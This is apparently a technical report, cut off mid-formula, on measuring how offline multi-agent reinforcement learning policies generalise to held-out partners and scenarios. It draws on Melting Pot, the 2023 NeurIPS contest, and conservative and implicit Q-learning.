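# Measuring the generalisation gap of offline multi-agent reinforcement learning on held-out scenarios

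## What is being measured: recorded play, familiar scenarios and held-out scenarios

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next action. Its return is the total reward over an episode, which is one game from start to finish. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the aim of training as finding the policy with the highest expected return. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, where each agent's return depends on the actions of all the agents.

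Agents usually train online: they play, and the training algorithm adjusts their policies based on the results. This takes a lot of play. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) trained each of their baseline agents for a billion steps in *Melting Pot 2.0*, a suite of multi-agent test games. That much play is feasible in a simulator but not on a working railway. Formanek and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline MARL*, list train networks, ride-sharing fleets and satellite communication among the possible uses of multi-agent learning, and name access to accurate and efficient simulators as a key difficulty.

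Offline multi-agent reinforcement learning trains policies on a fixed set of recorded episodes, with no further interaction with the environment. The policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the recordings is called the behaviour policy, and it may be a poor one. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, 2026) uses episodes saved at fixed intervals while a team of agents was still learning online, so its data range from early attempts to finished play. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions and ignores the rewards. Offline reinforcement learning proper also uses the rewards, so it can favour better recorded actions over more frequent ones.

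The generalisation gap is the difference between a policy's scores in scenarios that its training data covered and its scores in scenarios kept out of that data. Researchers use it to measure how far a policy trained on recorded play generalises beyond its recordings. Recorded play and held-out scenarios were both in use before this gap was measured. *Molten Pot*, a 2026 benchmark, combined recorded play with separate training and test sets of social scenarios.

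### Substrates, partners and scenarios

This report uses "scenario" as the first version of Melting Pot defined it. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) splits a multi-agent game into its physical part and its players. The physical part, called the substrate, consists of the map, objects, rules and rewards. The agents under evaluation form the focal population. The background population consists of pre-trained agents that interact with the focal agents but are not themselves evaluated. A scenario combines a substrate with a specific background population and assignment of player slots to the two populations.

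Leibo and colleagues illustrate the purpose with the example of a maker of self-driving cars. The maker's fleet is the focal population, the roads and traffic rules would be the substrate, and human drivers and competitors' cars make up the background. The maker does not know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and the fraction may change from day to day. Each mix is a different scenario on the same roads. A scenario's score is the mean return of the focal players alone.

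Cooperative benchmarks mostly use tasks instead of scenarios. A task is one configuration of an environment. In the simulated warehouse that Hidaoui and colleagues use, a task is a layout of shelves and a number of robots. One joint policy controls all the robots and they share a single reward, so there is no background population. When measuring a generalisation gap, a task has the same role as a scenario in Melting Pot.

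A scenario is in-distribution if the training data included recorded episodes from it, and out-of-distribution if the data included none. A test on an out-of-distribution scenario is zero-shot when the policy gets no further training on that scenario before it is scored.

### Why a new partner amounts to a new environment

Every substrate has a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state of the game from the current state and the actions of all players. Take a game with one focal player and one background player, and hold the background player's policy g fixed. The focal player then faces a transition function of its own, which averages over whatever the partner might do:

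T′(next state | state, a) = Σ_b g(b | state) · T(next state | state, a, b)

Here a is the focal player's action, b runs over the partner's possible actions, and the state must include anything the partner remembers. The reward function is averaged in the same way. Leibo and colleagues apply this step to games of any size, reducing an N-player game with fixed background policies to an equivalent, smaller game for the focal players only. Replacing g with another policy changes T′, even though T, the map and the rules stay the same.

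Researchers commonly treat other agents as part of the environment. In independent learning, as Murphy describes it, each agent treats all the others this way and trains with an ordinary single-agent algorithm. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that unfamiliar co-players and unfamiliar levels are mathematically the same problem, but they leave out multi-agent work because its methods differ so much. Multi-agent methods explicitly use the fact that the variation comes from other players, whose behaviour can reveal their policies during an episode and respond to what the focal agent does. The equivalence still explains why good play can collapse on a familiar map. A policy that works with one fixed set of co-players may, in the words of Leibo and colleagues, be "rendered useless if the co-players change".

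### Three uses of "out of distribution"

Much of the offline literature uses "out-of-distribution" to describe actions. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) defines out-of-distribution actions as those that do not occur in the dataset. Many offline methods estimate the value of each action, meaning the return to expect after taking it. If the behaviour policy never took an action, no recorded outcome can correct a wrong estimate of its value. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will then tend to pick one it has overrated. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means training the estimates to stay at or below the true values. With several agents, many more combinations of actions are missing from the data, since seven players with five actions each have 78,125 joint actions at every step.

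States can also be missing from the recordings. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, describes how a policy that imitates recorded actions may make one mistake, reach a state far from any in the recordings, and keep making mistakes. The bound on its total error grows at best with the square of the episode's length, while the bound for a learner that can practise online grows linearly. Missing actions and missing states are both problems even in the game that produced the data, without any new scenario.

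The phrase also applies to unseen partners. Melting Pot is designed for this case. Agapiou and colleagues allow unlimited training on the substrate and hold back only the background population, so the test measures mainly social generalisation and hardly any physical generalisation. They note that most work on generalisation in reinforcement learning concerns physical change. Hidaoui and colleagues study unseen physical environments, using test warehouses that differ from the training warehouses in features such as the number of shelves, their arrangement and the number of robots.

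The scenario gap concerns unseen partners and unseen physical environments. How well a method copes with actions missing from the recorded data is a separate measure, but the two are easy to confuse because a paper on offline learning may use the same term for both. A policy trained to be pessimistic about unrecorded actions can earn a good return in its training scenarios and still perform very poorly with a new partner.

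"In-distribution" also has more than one meaning. Weltevrede and colleagues test on different environments from those they train on, but call the problem in-distribution generalisation because they draw both sets from the same underlying distribution. Under the definition given above, which depends only on whether the data include episodes from a scenario, their test environments are out-of-distribution. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that "generalisation" can refer to new tasks, layouts or combinations of agents, and that it is often unclear whether success means zero-shot success or success after fine-tuning. They recommend stating what changes, when it changes and how much adaptation the test permits.

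### The gap, and an example with ten rounds

Write J(π, s) for the expected return of policy π in scenario s. With n training scenarios s₁ to sₙ and k test scenarios t₁ to tₖ, the generalisation gap is the mean return over the former minus the mean return over the latter:

Gap(π) = [J(π, s₁) + … + J(π, sₙ)] / n − [J(π, t₁) + … + J(π, tₖ)] / k

Kirk and colleagues give the same formula for single-agent problems. They take it from supervised learning, where the gap is test loss minus training loss, and reverse the order because a higher return is better, unlike a higher loss. A positive gap means the policy does worse in the scenarios it has no data from. They recommend using the gap alongside the test return, not alone, because a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero.

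The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the arithmetic. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In this example, each game lasts ten rounds, and all the recorded episodes are against a partner that always cooperates. The behaviour policy tried both moves.

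In these recordings, every cooperation earned 3, every defection earned 5, and the partner kept cooperating after every defection. An offline learner that learns correctly from the rewards will always defect. Against the recorded partner, this policy earns 10 × 5 = 50, the maximum possible.

The policy is then tested with a partner that plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the policy's previous move. The policy earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14.

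| Partner | Partner's next move after a cooperation | Partner's next move after a defection | Ten-round return of "always defect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates (training) | Cooperate | Cooperate | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat (test) | Cooperate | Defect | 14 |

The raw gap is 50 − 14 = 36. Both scenarios have the same payoffs and number of rounds. They differ only in how the partner responds to a defection, which is part of the transition function the focal player faces.

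The learner made no error with the data it had. Another ten thousand episodes against the same partner would not help, because defecting would still earn 5 and cooperating 3. Pessimism about unrecorded actions would not help either, because the recordings contain plenty of both moves. However, they contain no round in which the partner defects. Tit-for-tat defects from the second round on, so from the third round on the policy has to choose its move just after a defection it never saw in the recordings. The policy does not account for all of the 36-point gap, since no policy can earn 50 against tit-for-tat. Splitting the gap into parts requires a reference for the test scenario, such as the return of a specialist (a policy trained on that scenario), or the regret, which is the best achievable return minus the return the policy obtained.

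### Social dilemmas that unfold over time, and Clean Up

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect. Game theorists label its four payoffs T for the temptation to exploit a cooperator (5 above), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2022) lists the formal conditions for a social dilemma: R exceeds both P and S, 2R exceeds T + S, and players have at least one of two motives for defecting, greed (T exceeds R) or fear (P exceeds S). The prisoner's dilemma has both motives. This definition is slightly wider than the informal one, because it includes games such as the stag hunt, where a player's only reason to defect is fear that the other will.

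In real dilemmas, defecting is rarely a single action. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) extended the idea to games with a map and many time steps, in which cooperation and defection are whole policies. The researcher picks one set of policies that count as cooperating and another that count as defecting, lets them play one another from some state of the game, and enters their long-run payoffs as T, R, P and S. If the payoffs from some states meet the conditions above, the game is a sequential social dilemma. Cooperativeness in such games comes in degrees, so the line between cooperation and defection depends partly on the threshold the researcher sets on some measure of behaviour.

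Clean Up, one of the Melting Pot substrates, is the running example. Agapiou and colleagues' version has seven players, an orchard and a river. A player's only reward is 1 for each apple it collects. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, which slows the growth of apples and, beyond a certain level, stops it. Any player can remove a little pollution, but only from close by, so it has to leave the orchard and stop collecting apples while it cleans. Players can also zap one another with a beam that removes the victim from the game for 50 steps.

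A clean river is a public good because everyone can eat the apples it makes possible, whether or not they helped clean it. The group does best if somebody keeps the pollution low, but each player would rather someone else did it. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) attributes the dilemma in its version of the game to greed, meaning that a player among cooperators earns more by defecting than by cooperating.

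In Clean Up, the best behaviour for a focal player depends heavily on the background players. In one scenario, three focal players join four background players that spend much of their time cleaning and rarely eat, and the focal players do best if they stay in the orchard and never clean. In another, four focal players join three free riders, background players that eat but never clean. If the focal players behave as in the first scenario, nobody cleans, the pollution passes the threshold and the apples stop growing for all seven players.

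Partners can also differ in much smaller ways. Agapiou and colleagues include one background player that starts to clean when at least two others are cleaning, and another that waits for three. Six focal players that always send two of their group to clean the river would get help from the first background player but not the second.

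## 2021 to 2024: held-out co-players become a test set

Before 2021, researchers usually evaluated multi-agent policies with the same partners used in training. Leibo and colleagues knew of no multi-agent benchmark designed mainly to measure generalisation, although separate test sets had long been standard in image recognition and other supervised learning.

In reinforcement learning, the main obstacle to making a test set was the work of building new environments to test on, which Leibo and colleagues liken to designing and programming a new computer game. In image recognition, a researcher can simply label more pictures and keep them out of training. Without a supply of new environments, reinforcement learning researchers often had only the training score, which can mislead in a multi-agent game. Agapiou and colleagues warn that agents may seem to make progress when they are only adapting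 more and more closely to each other's behaviour.

Some individual games were exceptions. Developers tested their StarCraft II, Dota and Capture the Flag agents against opponents held out of training, and the agents eventually beat human professionals. In Robert Axelrod's tournaments, which he described in 1984, each strategy played against strategies written by other research groups.

Melting Pot made such tests practical across many games. Each new partner on a familiar map creates a new test environment. Leibo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to produce the partners, then kept them out of training.

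### The protocol step by step

A research group may train on the substrate with any method and for as long as it likes, but without access to the background population. During training, it may show an agent its co-players' observations and rewards. The scenarios don't provide this information, so a policy that depends on it will do badly there. Training produces a focal population, which in the simplest case is a set of agents that are equally likely to be picked to play.

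The agents in the 2021 paper, the baselines in Melting Pot 2.0 and the learning agents in the 2023 contest all trained online by playing the game, and their developers could always generate more play. None of the three projects tested offline learning.

For the test, the evaluator fills each focal slot by an independent draw from the focal population. Suppose seven agents train together on Clean Up, and two of them become full-time cleaners while the other five only eat. The group does well in training because both cleaners are always present. In a scenario with four focal slots, though, the chance of drawing no cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or about 26%. Leibo and colleagues chose independent draws to penalise a fixed division of labour. Players can still divide the work, but they have to work out who does what during the episode.

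The background players, which Leibo and colleagues call bots, are also trained agents. A designer chooses how a bot should behave and writes a reward for that behaviour. The reward can use any event the substrate records, such as one player zapping another or eating an apple. Learning is therefore easier for a bot than for the focal agents, which learn from the image on the screen and the game's own reward. When a behaviour is too complicated for a single reward, the designer trains the bot to pursue several simple goals and writes a short script that switches between them, as with the Clean Up bot that cleans only when others are cleaning.

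The bots must also function alongside focal agents that do not exist yet, so Leibo and colleagues trained them with some agents likely to behave like future focal agents. Finally, they ran each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and rejected those that did not behave as the designer intended. This takes far less labour than building a new game, but it does not settle whether such bots can stand in for real partners.

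A scenario is in resident mode when focal players outnumber background players, and in visitor mode when focal players are the minority. Resident scenarios mostly test whether the focal group keeps cooperating when a few unfamiliar players are present, while visitor scenarios often test whether a newcomer can learn the conventions of an established group. A third mode, universalisation, has no background players. The evaluator draws one policy and copies it into every slot to see what happens if everyone behaves the same way. Because a developer could build this into training, Leibo and colleagues use it to diagnose failures and do not count it as a test of generalisation.

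The score is the focal per-capita return. For a scenario with m focal players it is

Score = (1/m) · Σ_i E[R_i], summed over the focal players only,

where E[R_i] is the expected return of player i. If four focal players in Clean Up collect 30, 30, 10 and 10 apples, the score is 20, however many apples the three background players ate. A focal population can therefore raise its score at the expense of the strangers. Leibo and colleagues proposed two secondary measures to reveal this, the mean return of the background players and the equality of their returns. The main score does not include either of them.

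### What the 2021 tests found

The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, with two to sixteen players. It covered pure competition, pure common interest and many mixtures of the two. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms: A3C, an established general-purpose method; V-MPO, then among the best on single-agent benchmarks; and OPRE, designed for games with several agents. They ran each algorithm once per substrate. They also trained a "prosocial" version of each, in which every agent received the group's mean reward instead of its own. They did not train the prosocial versions on zero-sum games, where the mean is always zero.

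Two further agents gave the scores a scale. One chose its actions at random. The other, called an exploiter, was an A3C agent trained directly on the test scenario, which makes it a specialist in the sense used here. For each scenario, Leibo and colleagues then rescaled the returns so that the worst agent got 0 and the best got 1:

Normalised score = (return − worst return) / (best return − worst return)

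V-MPO came first on average, followed by OPRE and A3C. The prosocial agents did worse overall than those trained for individual reward. In Stag Hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, prosocial OPRE and prosocial A3C scored about as well as the ordinary versions in training. In the test scenarios, their scores fell closer to the random agent's. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had met only cooperators in training and had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. The ten-round example above showed the reverse, with a policy that had learned always to defect meeting a partner that retaliated. In both cases, training with the original partners did not reward the policy for handling other kinds of partner.

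Clean Up was an exception, because only the prosocial agents learned policies significantly better than random. Cleaning raises the shared reward that prosocial agents are trained on, but an agent trained on its own reward has little reason to learn to clean.

Poor generalisation does not explain all of the prosocial agents' deficit. A shared reward also hampers training, because it makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions helped, and the agent may learn to do nothing while others earn its reward. The clearest evidence about generalisation to new partners comes from the games where the two kinds of agent did equally well in training but differently in the test. Even so, each algorithm was trained only once on each substrate, so the results are better evidence for a general pattern than for the size of any one difference.

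Interpreting a low test score also requires the training score. In Collaborative Cooking, where players prepare dishes together, no agent beat the random agent even in training. The agents had not learned the task, so their low scores with new partners are not evidence about generalisation. In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, by contrast, OPRE did well in training and with new partners but poorly in universalisation, because its agents had specialised and copies of one specialist could not keep all the reactions going.

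Leibo and colleagues presented the training scores alongside the scenario scores but did not calculate a generalisation gap. The normalised scores are not suited to calculating one because 0 and 1 correspond to different returns in each scenario, so a training score of 0.8 and a test score of 0.5 may reflect almost any difference in return.

### Melting Pot 2.0: roles, a shaky scale and two kinds of curve

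In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues enlarged the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. They also added roles, so that players in the same game can differ in what they see, what they can do or what they are rewarded for. In Allelopathic Harvest, for example, sixteen players tend 348 berry plants, which they can replant in red, green or blue. A ripe berry is worth 2 to a player who prefers its colour and 1 to anyone else. By default, eight players prefer red and eight green.

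The chance that a berry ripens at any step is proportional to the number of plants of its colour. If the three colours are evenly split, each has 116 plants. If everyone plants the same colour, it has 348, and every berry ripens three times as fast. A player who prefers red does best in an all-red field, but an all-green field is still better than an even mixture. An average berry in the mixture is worth 4/3 to that player, compared with 1 in the green field, but the green field yields three times as many berries. In one scenario, four focal players who prefer red join twelve background players who plant green, and the four do best if they plant green too. In another, the twelve background players plant red. A developer has to submit a policy for each role without knowing which mix of roles and planting customs the policy will meet.

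The new release also showed that the scale from 0 to 1 could be unreliable. Exploiters are meant to set the top of the scale, but in eleven scenarios, including the Clean Up scenario with three free riders, they did no better than the random agent. In five more, Agapiou and colleagues had to replace an exploiter that had failed in the same way. Leibo and colleagues had already found that exploiters did badly in Clean Up because each pursued its own reward in a game that requires cooperation. When the exploiter fails, the best score in the table may be far below what is achievable, and the other agents look better than they are.

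The random baseline, which sets the bottom of the scale, can also make normalised scores misleading. In Coins, a player gets 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Random play produces a large negative return. Suppose it earns −100, the best agent earns 2 and another agent earns 0. The second agent's normalised score is 100/102, or 0.98, although it has learned nothing about cooperating. These numbers are invented, but Agapiou and colleagues report the same effect: all their agents scored well on Coins, although none had learned to cooperate. In one set of Collaborative Cooking scenarios, the random agent came first because it stayed out of the way of the competent bots.

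ACB, the agent formerly called A3C, moved from last place to first in the ranking of algorithms, ahead of V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues mainly credit the addition of PopArt, a component that rescales the learner's value estimates and that V-MPO already had in 2021. They caution that they had not tuned any of the algorithms carefully, which matters if adding one component can move an algorithm from last place to first.

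Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but they did best in Clean Up, two of the apple-harvesting games, and the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt games. Stag Hunt had been a main example of their failure a year earlier. The substrates, bots and agents had all changed since then, so comparing the two results does not show what caused the difference. Together, the results support the modest conclusion that neither kind of reward produces agents that cope with every kind of partner.

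The most useful addition for measuring a gap was a set of learning curves. Agapiou and colleagues saved copies of each focal population at regular intervals during training, scored every copy in the training environment and in each test scenario, and plotted the mean return over three runs. The curves show whether further training also helps with unfamiliar partners or only with familiar ones. They use returns instead of normalised scores, so readers can subtract one value from another.

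Such a difference still combines several effects. The training environment contains only focal players, whereas a Clean Up scenario may contain free riders who eat some of the apples, so even a perfect policy would earn less. Each agent could also occupy only one slot per episode in training, but in the test it could be drawn several times and have to play with copies of itself.

### The nine Clean Up scenarios

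Agapiou and colleagues describe nine scenarios for Clean Up, all with seven players and the same rules. The number of focal players varies from two to six.

| Scenario | Focal + background players | What the background players do | What works for the focal players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 + 4 | Clean much of the time and rarely eat, whatever the visitors do | Eat and never clean |
| 1 | 4 + 3 | Eat and never clean | Do all the cleaning, preferably all four at once |
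| 2 | 3 + 4 | Alternate between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 of eating, starting with cleaning | Clean while the background players eat |
| 3 | 3 + 4 | Alternate in the same way, starting with eating | Clean while the background players eat, and do not give up on them in the first 200 steps |
| 4 | 6 + 1 | Cleans when at least two others are cleaning | Have at least two players spend some time cleaning |
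| 5 | 5 + 2 | Each cleans when at least three others are cleaning | Have at least three players spend some time cleaning |
| 6 | 6 + 1 | Cleans when at least three others are cleaning | Have at least three players spend some time cleaning |
| 7 | 2 + 5 | Each cleans when at least three others are cleaning | Get the cleaning started once, then eat |
| 8 | 6 + 1 | Cleans for the first 200 steps, then only if others do | Clean enough to keep the background player at it |

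A focal population that never cleans does best in scenario 0 and fails in scenario 1, as described earlier. It also fails in scenarios 4 to 7, because nobody ever starts to clean. In scenarios 2 and 3 it can benefit from the background players cleaning half of the time, and in scenario 8 from their cleaning during the first 200 steps. The same policy can therefore score very well or very badly depending on which scenarios a benchmark puts in its test set.

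A population that always cleans has the opposite problem. It copes with the free riders in scenario 1 but wastes time cleaning in scenario 0, when it could be eating.

Scenarios 2 and 3 differ only in which half of the cycle comes first. During the first 200 steps of scenario 3, the background players look exactly like the free riders of scenario 1. A focal player that classifies them as free riders too early may start zapping them, and Agapiou and colleagues expect some populations to lose reward this way. The focal players therefore need to watch the others for a while and revise that classification if necessary.

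The thresholds interact with the number of background players. In scenario 5, each of the two background players counts towards the other's threshold, so it is easier to get both cleaning. Together they then produce close to the best rate of apple growth without help. In scenario 7, five such players can keep each other cleaning indefinitely once they have started. Agapiou and colleagues write that at least three members of the focal population have to start them off, but the scenario has only two focal players, who cannot reach the threshold on their own if it really is three.

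### The 2023 contest and its hidden scenarios

All of these scenarios were public, so developers could study them and design policies to suit them. A contest at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine-learning conference, added scenarios that the developers could not see. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that the contest attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams.

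The contest used four substrates, including Clean Up and Allelopathic Harvest. In the third, Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena, eight players collect tokens that represent cooperation or defection, then meet in pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma in which their tokens determine their moves. In the fourth, Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn reward by claiming walls. They can also break through walls and remove other players from the game.

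The contest had 22 public scenarios, including the nine for Clean Up, and 51 hidden ones. The organisers generated the hidden scenarios from the same distribution and varied the number of focal players and the kinds of bot. Participants could use the public scenarios however they wished, including for training, whereas the 2021 protocol allowed no training in any scenario. In effect the contest had separate training and test scenarios, as the later offline benchmarks do, but its learning agents still trained by playing.

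| Phase | Scenarios | What the teams had | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | The bots' code and descriptions, and their own scores | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 hidden | Their own scores only | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 hidden | No feedback | 80 | 23 | 8 |

Teams could test on part of the hidden set before the final phase. AIcrowd (2023), the platform that hosted the contest, announced on its contest page that the practice scores would come from new validation scenarios resembling the final ones. According to Trivedi and colleagues, the organisers drew these 12 scenarios from the final 51. The practice phase lasted ten days and AIcrowd allowed two submissions a day, so a team could see up to 20 scores on scenarios that later counted towards its rank. Ranking teams only on the other 39 scenarios,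 which were entirely new to them, would have been a stricter test.

In each phase, eight teams beat the best baseline, though they may not have been the same eight. The 23 teams in the final had also chosen which of their submissions to enter. Still, the hidden scenarios do not seem to have caused a general collapse in performance. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the hidden scenarios may have been more like the public ones than intended. If so, a small drop between the two sets is partly due to how the organisers built the split.

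For the ranking, AIcrowd normalised the score in each scenario so that the worst Melting Pot 2.0 baseline got 0 and the best got 1. It averaged these scores within each substrate and then across the four substrates. Scores could exceed 1, so a very high score in one substrate could make up for failures in others. A hypothetical team scoring 3.0, 1.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in the four substrates would average 1.2 and count as better than the best baseline, despite falling far short of it in two of them. In practice, the two highest-ranked teams excelled in a few substrates and did very badly in others, and Trivedi and colleagues conclude that a ranking for each substrate would have been better.

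The winning entry used no learning. Its developers wrote a separate set of rules for each game, watched how the rules performed and refined them. Other high-ranking teams used reinforcement learning with hand-made rewards, or combined it with imitation. One of them, MeltingTeam, tried training with bots from the public scenarios and found that this slowed training without helping much. It also tried switching between scenarios from one episode to the next, but training became unstable because the rewards differed so much in size. The team attributed the slowdown to implementation difficulties and gave up the switching for lack of time, so its results are only weak evidence against training with varied partners.

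### Agents that recognise their own side

Several teams noticed that their agents would do better if they could tell each other apart from the background players. The game does not label the players, so the teams devised signals their agents could use to recognise each other.

In the winning entry for Clean Up, all focal agents first line up at the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the rest harvest apples. A cleaner may switch to harvesting if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if enough other players have appeared in the water. Agents from another team, monkey_king, line up by step 30, count their teammates and divide the jobs. If there are three focal agents, one cleans and two eat, while in groups of four or more, one cleans, a second cleans when necessary and the others eat.

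The winner's agents in Territory: Rooms begin with a fixed routine of turning and firing the beam that claims walls, so a neighbour that does not perform it must be a background player. The agents then try to get such players within range and zap them. Trivedi and colleagues show a video of similar behaviour, in which two focal agents remove the only background player and divide the territory between them.

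In the entries that Trivedi and colleagues describe in detail, people programmed the signals for this coordination, although the paper's wording sometimes suggests that agents learned it. MeltingTeam's learning agents did not achieve similar coordination. The team thought the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma game was to cooperate with focal players and defect against the others, but it could not distinguish the two groups from images alone, so it trained its agents simply to cooperate.

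These signals defeat one of the protocol's safeguards. The evaluator draws focal policies independently so that developers cannot fix the division of labour in advance. But identical copies of one program all contain the whole plan, so they can use a signal to identify each other and assign roles within the first 35 steps.

Held-out co-players also change what a high score means. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* (2023) had described settings in which agents would need to cooperate to earn a high per-capita return. But a group whose members cooperate only with each other can also earn a high return, because the score excludes the background players' returns. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low ones, and that this problem was worst among hard-coded entries.

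Such a policy generalises in one respect, because its signal works with any background player that does not happen to imitate it. A new set of bots may therefore hardly affect the score. In a resident scenario, where most players are focal, the internal plan can account for most of the return. A small difference between the public and hidden scores would then reflect how little the policy depends on strangers, and would not be evidence that it had learned to work with them. Reporting the background players' return as well would help separate these cases, and Trivedi and colleagues recommend using several measures of welfare in future contests.

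### Capability profiles from the scenario scores

An average over 51 scenarios does not show which kinds of partner a policy can handle, so Trivedi and colleagues fitted a capability profile to the scores of each of eight entries. They labelled every scenario with its substrate and its demands, such as acting as a visitor or defending against attack. Their statistical model estimates each entry's ability for each demand, compares that ability with the demand, and multiplies the results to predict the score, so success on one demand cannot fully make up for failure on another.

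The winning team's entry had high abilities for visiting, defence and flexibility, but one of the lowest for the prisoner's dilemma game. Team 11, near the bottom overall, had the highest ability in Allelopathic Harvest. The profile also predicted scores better than a plain average did. For the winning team's entry, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.048 to 0.032, and a less interpretable prediction method reduced it further, to 0.014. However, each entry had only 51 cases, and a tenth of them were used for testing, so each of the three repeats tested predictions on only about five cases.

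Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, returned to the same contest with a model restricted to social demands. From an original list of 16 they kept seven: time pressure, reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, following conventions, being a visitor and dealing with prosocial newcomers. They dropped duplicates and any demand that did not go with lower scores. Each demand is either present in a scenario or absent, and the predicted score is a product of seven factors:

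Predicted score = λ₁ · λ₂ · … · λ₇

If demand j is present, λ_j is the entry's ability for it, θ_j. If it is absent, λ_j is a "base chance", ρ, the same for all demands. With ρ = 0.95 and no demands present, the prediction is 0.95⁷, or 0.70. Adding one demand for which the entry's ability is 0.5 lowers the prediction to 0.95⁶ × 0.5, or 0.37.

The higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances but not consistently higher social abilities. Some lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity and on following conventions. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought little benefit. They suggest that this may apply to some learning agents as well as to the hard-coded winner.

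The form of the model weakens this argument somewhat. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that many of the demands occur in only a few scenarios. When a scenario has only one of the seven demands, six of the seven factors are the base chance, so an entry with a high average score will tend to get a high base chance wherever its points came from. The model also does not include the substrate, so a team that did extremely well in one game could get a high base chance for that reason alone. The videos and the background players' returns are more direct evidence that some high scores did not depend on cooperating with strangers.

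Tešić and colleagues also tested the profiles' predictions almost entirely on scenarios that the model had already fitted. For most entries, they had 816 data points, one for every five episodes in each of the 51 scenarios, and they set aside a fifth of the points for testing rather than a fifth of the scenarios. The model's measured accuracy therefore applies to further episodes with the same background players. A test with new players would have to hold out whole scenarios.

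## 2020 to 2025: offline learning is tested where it was trained, then a gap is measured

While the Melting Pot projects tested agents with new partners, other researchers worked on learning from recordings. Most of their methods came from single-agent problems, and they mainly tried to handle actions missing from the data. For several years they tested almost every policy in the same environment that had produced its recordings.

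### Missing actions and three responses

Many offline methods build on Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. For each recorded step, the learner moves its estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward and s′ is the next state. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. The maximum is over every action a′ available in s′, whether or not an agent took it.

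Suppose s′ offers five actions, each truly worth 10. The recordings contain two of them, and the learner values both correctly. It can only guess the values of the other three, and its guesses are 4, 9 and 16. These are slightly too low on average, but the target uses the maximum, which is 16. With γ = 0.99, the next state then adds 15.84 to the target instead of 9.9. Later updates pass the error back to earlier states.

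Behaviour cloning avoids the problem by not estimating values at all. It minimises

L(π) = −E_D[log π(a | s)]

where D is the dataset, E_D the average over its recorded states and actions, and π(a | s) the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. The loss is lowest when the policy chooses actions as often as the behaviour policy did.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) keeps the value estimates but adds a penalty. In the notation of *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), slightly simplified, the learner minimises

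L(Q) = α · (E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_D[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_D[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

The first average, E_μ, uses states from the data and actions from another policy μ, often the one in training. The weight α sets how strong the penalty is, and y is a target like the one above, except that the policy in training picks the next action. The first term pushes down the values of actions the policy is likely to pick, the second pushes up the values of recorded actions, and the squared error ties the estimates to the recorded rewards. In the example, the penalty pushes down the overestimated 16, and no recorded outcome pushes it back up. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes recorded actions as "anchored" by the squared error. With a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy falls below its true value. This guarantee applies only to the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for a common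 recorded action can still be too high.

Implicit Q-learning, from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), never consults the value of an unrecorded action. It learns a second function, V(s), for the value of a state, by minimising

L(V) = E_D[|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²], with u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

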